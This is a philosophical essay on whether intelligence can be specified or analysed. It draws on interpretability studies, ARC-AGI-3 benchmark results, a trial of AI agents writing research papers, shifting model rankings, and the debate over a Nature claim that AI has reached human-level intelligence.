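Complete access to a machine does not guarantee that we can understand it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and other early computers. Another team had photographed the chip and mapped the connections of all 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

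They removed the simulated transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for just one game. But each transistor contributes to some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that many programs may need, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. An analysis of the wiring was no more helpful, because it sorted the transistors into several types although the chip has only one.

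Yet the chip has a short analysis, which most computer science students learn. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and goes on to the next. Jonas and Kording did not find this analysis with the methods they tried, so researchers' failure to analyse a network is weak evidence that no analysis exists. The chip is also a small counterexample to the construction premise. People needed to know what a transistor does, but not what a register is, to make a working copy from the map, though the original designers knew both.

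Jonas and Kording also discuss a view that provides a strict test for claims of success. On this view, people understand part of a system when they can describe it accurately enough to replace it with a synthetic part. Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition comes close to passing, since their formulas replaced most of the units in a layer. The accounts of Claude do not come close, because nobody could run the researchers' diagrams in place of the model, although the researchers could predict how some changes would affect its answers.

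### The training recipe as the only short account

Kording later gave a reason to think that some networks have no short analysis. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network consists of millions of connection strengths. Specialists understand the code, but Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels they understand how the trained network tells a cat from a dog.

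They explain the difference by comparing two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Many books teach Go, but nobody has found a comparable set of rules for it. They think much of the world is more like Go. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. These facts don't follow from any principle, and people know facts like them about thousands of kinds of object. Any system with as much knowledge must store these facts somewhere. The only short description of such a system may therefore be the recipe for making it: the design of the network, the learning rule, the objective and a pointer to the data.

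If they are right, the analysis premise is true of large trained networks in one important sense. The objection still fails, because the training procedure is short enough to write down and following it produces the machine.

Their argument is more convincing about knowledge than about intelligence. Nobody can shorten a telephone directory much, but the method for looking up a number is simple. Likewise, a model's facts about balloons might have no short description, while the mechanisms that find and combine facts might have one. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of such mechanisms, including features for addition that the model used both in sums and in quite different contexts. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) also predicts that researchers can find shorter descriptions of trained networks, and describes the data as the part that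 is clearly hard to compress.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers a general reason to expect some structure. A network that handles new cases must have captured regularities in its data, and a regularity allows a shorter description. This is true, but a shorter description can still be too long for anyone to read, as is the list of a large model's connection strengths, even though it is far shorter than Block's list of conversations.

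Lillicrap and Kording leave the question open. They accept that people may one day understand such networks, that someone may prove this impossible, and that only an intelligence greater than ours may be able to understand them. In the last case, an analysis would exist that no person could follow.

### Explaining an answer and explaining intelligence

Even if researchers could trace every answer a model gives, they would not necessarily have explained intelligence. They could say why the model answered "Austin", just as an engineer can say why a pocket calculator displays 12. To explain intelligence, they would also have to say which mechanisms make the model intelligent and why, and whether a machine without them could be intelligent too. Networks use various mechanisms for modular addition, so an explanation of one model may not apply to others.

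These results are therefore mainly evidence against the claim that nobody can specify what an intelligent system does. They refute it for modular addition and weaken it a little for a few kinds of reasoning in language models. They do not define intelligence, and researchers already rely on an everyday understanding of words such as "planning" and "reasoning" to decide what to look for and what to call what they find.

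How much a catalogue of mechanisms leaves out depends on what intelligence is. If intelligence has one underlying principle, the catalogue could grow for decades without including it. If Minsky was right that there is no single trick, a good enough catalogue, with an account of how the mechanisms work together, would fully explain intelligence.

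## What would count as evidence, and what the record shows so far

Looking inside a network can settle only part of the dispute, because critics disagree about which mechanisms, if any, would amount to intelligence. Most readings of the objection also have consequences that people can test by observing what machines do. For the test to be fair, the critic has to say beforehand what she expects.

### What each reading predicts

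Critics who say that nobody can specify intelligence usually add that a machine can do only what somebody has specified. They should therefore expect machines to fail at open-ended work, where nobody can say in advance what a good answer will look like. Because every new technology fails at something, such failures support the objection only if they persist while the same machines get better at tasks with clear rules.

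A critic who thinks that intelligent beings share no single property should expect machines to be much better at some tasks than others. If abilities are separate, a developer can improve one without improving the others, so the ranking of two machines will depend on which tests people choose. If intelligence depends on the judge, we should expect people to change their verdict on a machine when they learn how it works, even if its performance stays the same. The construction premise implies that no machine will reach human level unless its makers had a theory of intelligence.

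| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can specify the capacity | Machines keep failing at open-ended work while they improve at well-defined tasks | Machines that do open-ended work as well as people |
| Intelligent beings share no single property | Uneven abilities, and rankings that change with the tests | Rankings that stay the same whatever the tests |
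| Intelligence depends on the judge | Verdicts that change when judges learn the mechanism | Informed and uninformed judges who agree |
| Nobody can build what nobody can analyse | No human-level machine without a theory of intelligence | One such machine |
| Nobody can define the word | Nothing about machines | A definition that most people accept |
| Machines only simulate intelligence | Nothing about behaviour, if the simulation may be perfect | No behaviour at all |

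Nothing a machine did could refute the claim that nobody can define "intelligence", or the claim that machines only simulate it. Both could be true even if machines ran every laboratory, so neither implies anything about what machines will be unable to do. A critic who relies on these claims also can't cite machines' mistakes as support, because if a mistake makes her more confident that a machine lacks intelligence, the absence of mistakes must make her less confident, at least slightly.

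The construction premise can also become untestable if its defenders are careless. When a machine succeeds, they can say its makers must have had a theory after all, perhaps a theory of learning. To keep the premise testable, they have to define "theory of intelligence" and "human level" in advance.

### Six months of scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes it as a successor to Chollet's puzzles. Chollet views intelligence as the efficient learning of new skills, so the foundation measures how many actions a player needs as well as whether the player finishes.

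When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent, according to the revised version of its paper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on the Standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies.

Astra scored 99.9 per cent on another harness, the Provider Adapter. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a game. On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses histories that would otherwise be too long for the model to process.

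| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out. It also corrects a popular comparison, which TNW had repeated, between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the earlier model had played on the Standard harness. TNW's headline slightly overstates the case. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter gives the model a better memory but no knowledge of the games, which the model still has to work out.

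The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is therefore the fair measure of how far models have come. It is less clear which score to compare with people's performance, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness, but someone who counts the memory as part of the system could reasonably prefer the higher score.

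The adapter's effect also makes the early failures harder to interpret. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when it was allowed to retain its reasoning and condense its history. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. A critic might have taken the low scores as a sign that machines cannot cope with unfamiliar situations, but they were partly due to a lack of memory.

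ARC Prize made a mistaken forecast of its own, that machines would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. Its human baseline came from tests of about 500 members of the public, and was the median number of actions among those who completed each level. On the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than this on 96 per cent of levels. The comparison covers only experience within the game, not what Astra learned in training or the cost. The run that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

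Astra's notes and programs give some idea of how it played. It invented a shorthand for the state of each game and for its plans, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program for finding routes, then others for combat and moving patrols. These programs contained rules that nobody had told it. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what it saw.

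### What a passed test shows

Each game, however, is a computer program with fixed rules and a definite goal, so its designers had already specified everything in it. ARC Prize says the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

Most benchmarks have a similar limit. A computer can mark a test only if somebody has written the marking rule, and people can write one only for the part of an ability where they can state what counts as success. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate what a system will do in practice because they favour tasks that are precisely specified and automatically graded. They add that benchmarks can also understate it. A critic can therefore accept every high score and say that it shows only that the tested part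 of intelligence can be specified.

This is a fair reply to anyone who treats a benchmark as a test of the whole of intelligence. But a marking rule for a game specifies only what counts as winning, not how to learn an unfamiliar game. If the critic said that nobody could build a machine that learns unfamiliar games, Astra is evidence against her. If she moves her claim to something untested each time a machine succeeds, she isn't predicting anything. She needs to name an ability before machines have it. Original research is a good candidate, because nobody can write down the right answer in advance.

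### Two research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent is a language model that can use tools and work for long periods without help. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for analysing tables have changed in character. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who had spent months on the same questions marked the results.

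Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra money for experiments and full web access. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers without anyone doing the engineering for them. Humans fixed a software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing.

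The original researchers gave the papers a 2 ("reject") and a 1 ("strong reject") on the conference's six-point scale. They thought the agents' early ideas were reasonable and much like their own first attempts, but that the agents went wrong when an idea failed a small test. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried several ways of detecting changed data and, when none worked, argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who marked that paper, called this "a huge leap".

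The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments, and these reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent spent the whole budget in just over two days. It found better data but still made no original contribution.

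This is close to what the specification reading predicts, and it fits Polanyi's account too. The agents succeeded at tasks where a program either runs or crashes, and failed when they had to judge whether a question was worth pursuing or an experiment was convincing. But differences in training could explain the results equally well. Developers can easily train a model on tasks that a computer can check, and they have far less to train it on when nobody can check the result automatically. In that case the weakness might disappear once developers find a usable way to judge research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might eventually provide one, though two bad papers can't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

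The study is also too small and too recent to show that the failure will last. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team released the expert reviews so that others could check them, and the papers' faults were serious enough that a more neutral reviewer would probably have rejected them too. But the experiments used models from before Astra, and ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so quickly that it would be rash to infer much about later models from these results.

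Beforehand, twelve specialists collaborating on the project gave a median estimate of 30 per cent for the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. This did not happen, so most of them had been too pessimistic about the engineering.

Writing a paper at this level is also a high standard for "human-level" AI, since few people could do it. The study is evidence that the agents did not match good researchers, but it doesn't show that they fell below ordinary human ability.

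Some AI-written papers have done better with reviewers who did not know their origin. In 2025, the developers of a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such successes, because developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Reviewing is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them.

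### Rankings that depend on the test

Recent evidence fits the prediction of uneven abilities. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on an index that combines nine tests, but it came first on only four of them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). On a separate programming index, it was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5.

Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led Meta's Muse Wonder by nine points on the combined index. But on a test of office work, Muse Wonder scored 1,659 and Gemini 4 Carbon 1,609. These are Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 50-point gap means that the stronger side should win about 57 per cent of comparisons. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from a Chinese developer, scored higher than both, with 1,678. Which of Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder a buyer would rank higher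 therefore depends on whether they go by office work or the combined index.

People's preferences vary by task as well. Users of the website Arena compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the results for 12 to 18 October. GPT-6 Astra ranked second for building the visible part of websites and ninth for programming in general, but was not in the overall top ten. But the gaps were often within the margins of error. Astra scored 1,542 ± 12 for programming, and the leader scored 1,562 ± 17.

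Such reversals are weak evidence that intelligence is not one thing. When two models are nearly equal overall, small differences in training can put either one ahead on a particular test, even if one general ability accounts for most of the variation in scores. The factor studies suggest that current models do have a strong common factor of this kind. Equally able people would show reversals too. A model that was far behind on most tests but far ahead on a demanding one would be stronger evidence. Chess computers fit that description, but they are built for a single purpose. General-purpose language models' scores on different tests have so far tended to rise together.

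### Verdicts that change with the mechanism

Hofstadter's change of mind about chess, like other cases of the AI effect, fits the view that intelligence depends on the judge. But a person may have a good reason to change her verdict. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in a comment at Daily Nous, compares the case to judging fruit in a grocery shop. A quick look is normally enough to tell that something grew on a tree, but a shopper who learned that people had spent years making convincing imitations would be right to check more carefully. Maudlin thinks the same answer is better evidence of intelligence when it comes from an unaided human brain than when it comes from a computer, because people know their own case and can expect other people to work similarly.

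A changed verdict doesn't by itself show that the judge's response helps to make something intelligent, because the new information may have changed what she expects the machine to do next. To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could show two groups the same long record of a machine's work, explain the mechanism to only one group, and then ask both how well the machine would do on new problems and whether it was intelligent. If the groups agreed about the problems but disagreed about its intelligence, that would support Turing's idea that intelligence is an "emotional" concept. Even then, Maudlin could reply that the informed group knew something relevant about how the machine reached its answers. The Turing tests of GPT-4.5 can't settle this, because their interrogators were trying to spot the human.

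### The claim in *Nature* and Feser's reply

Maudlin was responding to *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?*, in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks claim that machines have already reached human-level intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. As Johnson explains, they look for breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, or strong performance within each. They think current models have met every level of evidence they set except revolutionary discovery, which they do not require.

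They also deny that a system must be perfect or think as people do. Nor, they argue, does it need a body, since the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. According to Daily Nous, they say it need not set its own goals either, and compare language models to an oracle that answers accurately but only when asked. One reader there objected that Hawking did have a body and goals of his own. Another, Daniel Story, complained that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, criticises the question itself.

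The philosopher Edward Feser makes a more basic complaint in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He argues that the four never settle what intelligence is, and that their definition breaks three rules:

- It is circular if "cognitive tasks" means tasks that require intelligence.
- It is too broad, because a perfect imitation would meet it. A miner can't prove that he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, since pyrite is yellow too.
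- It describes the effects of intelligence instead of its essence. Water is clear and liquid at room temperature, but those features follow from its chemical nature.

The charge of circularity is the easiest to answer, because Chen and his colleagues can list the tasks without calling them cognitive, and they name several. The comparison with gold is harder for them, because they don't let any inspection of the mechanism overrule good performance. They say that we recognise clear cases of general intelligence without exact boundaries, and that we infer it in other people from behaviour. This is a reasonable way to use a family-resemblance concept, but it works best when new cases resemble the old ones in most respects, which language models do not.

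Feser himself thinks that intelligence can be analysed, and defines it as the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. A tester could invent a concept, explain it to a machine and check what the machine infers from it. Feser would not accept success as proof of intelligence, because he holds that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic, which is not real magic however good the tricks become, because the conjuror uses ordinary methods.

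The comparison works because "magic" means something that ordinary methods cannot produce, but whether the same is true of intelligence is the point in dispute. Neurons also respond to the physical properties of signals, so Feser needs a reason to treat brains differently. His reason, drawn from his wider philosophy, is that the human intellect is not wholly material. A reader who rejects that view has little reason to accept the comparison.

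Feser says he is making a conceptual point, not offering a rival explanation of the evidence, so no benchmark result could refute his claim. Yet he also notes that people can trip AI programs up, and says this reveals that the programs don't understand. When developers fix such errors, he counts the result as only a better simulation. But if the errors are evidence against understanding, their disappearance must be evidence for it.

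The article in *Nature* bears most directly on the construction premise. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful", and that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. If he and his colleagues are right that the models have human-level intelligence, people have built it without a theory of it, and the premise is false. A defender of the premise can answer that their standard is too low, but then has to propose a higher one. She might require a system to answer an open research question well enough to satisfy the people who asked it, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed to do. Few humans could meet that standard either, but it would give the premise a definite prediction.
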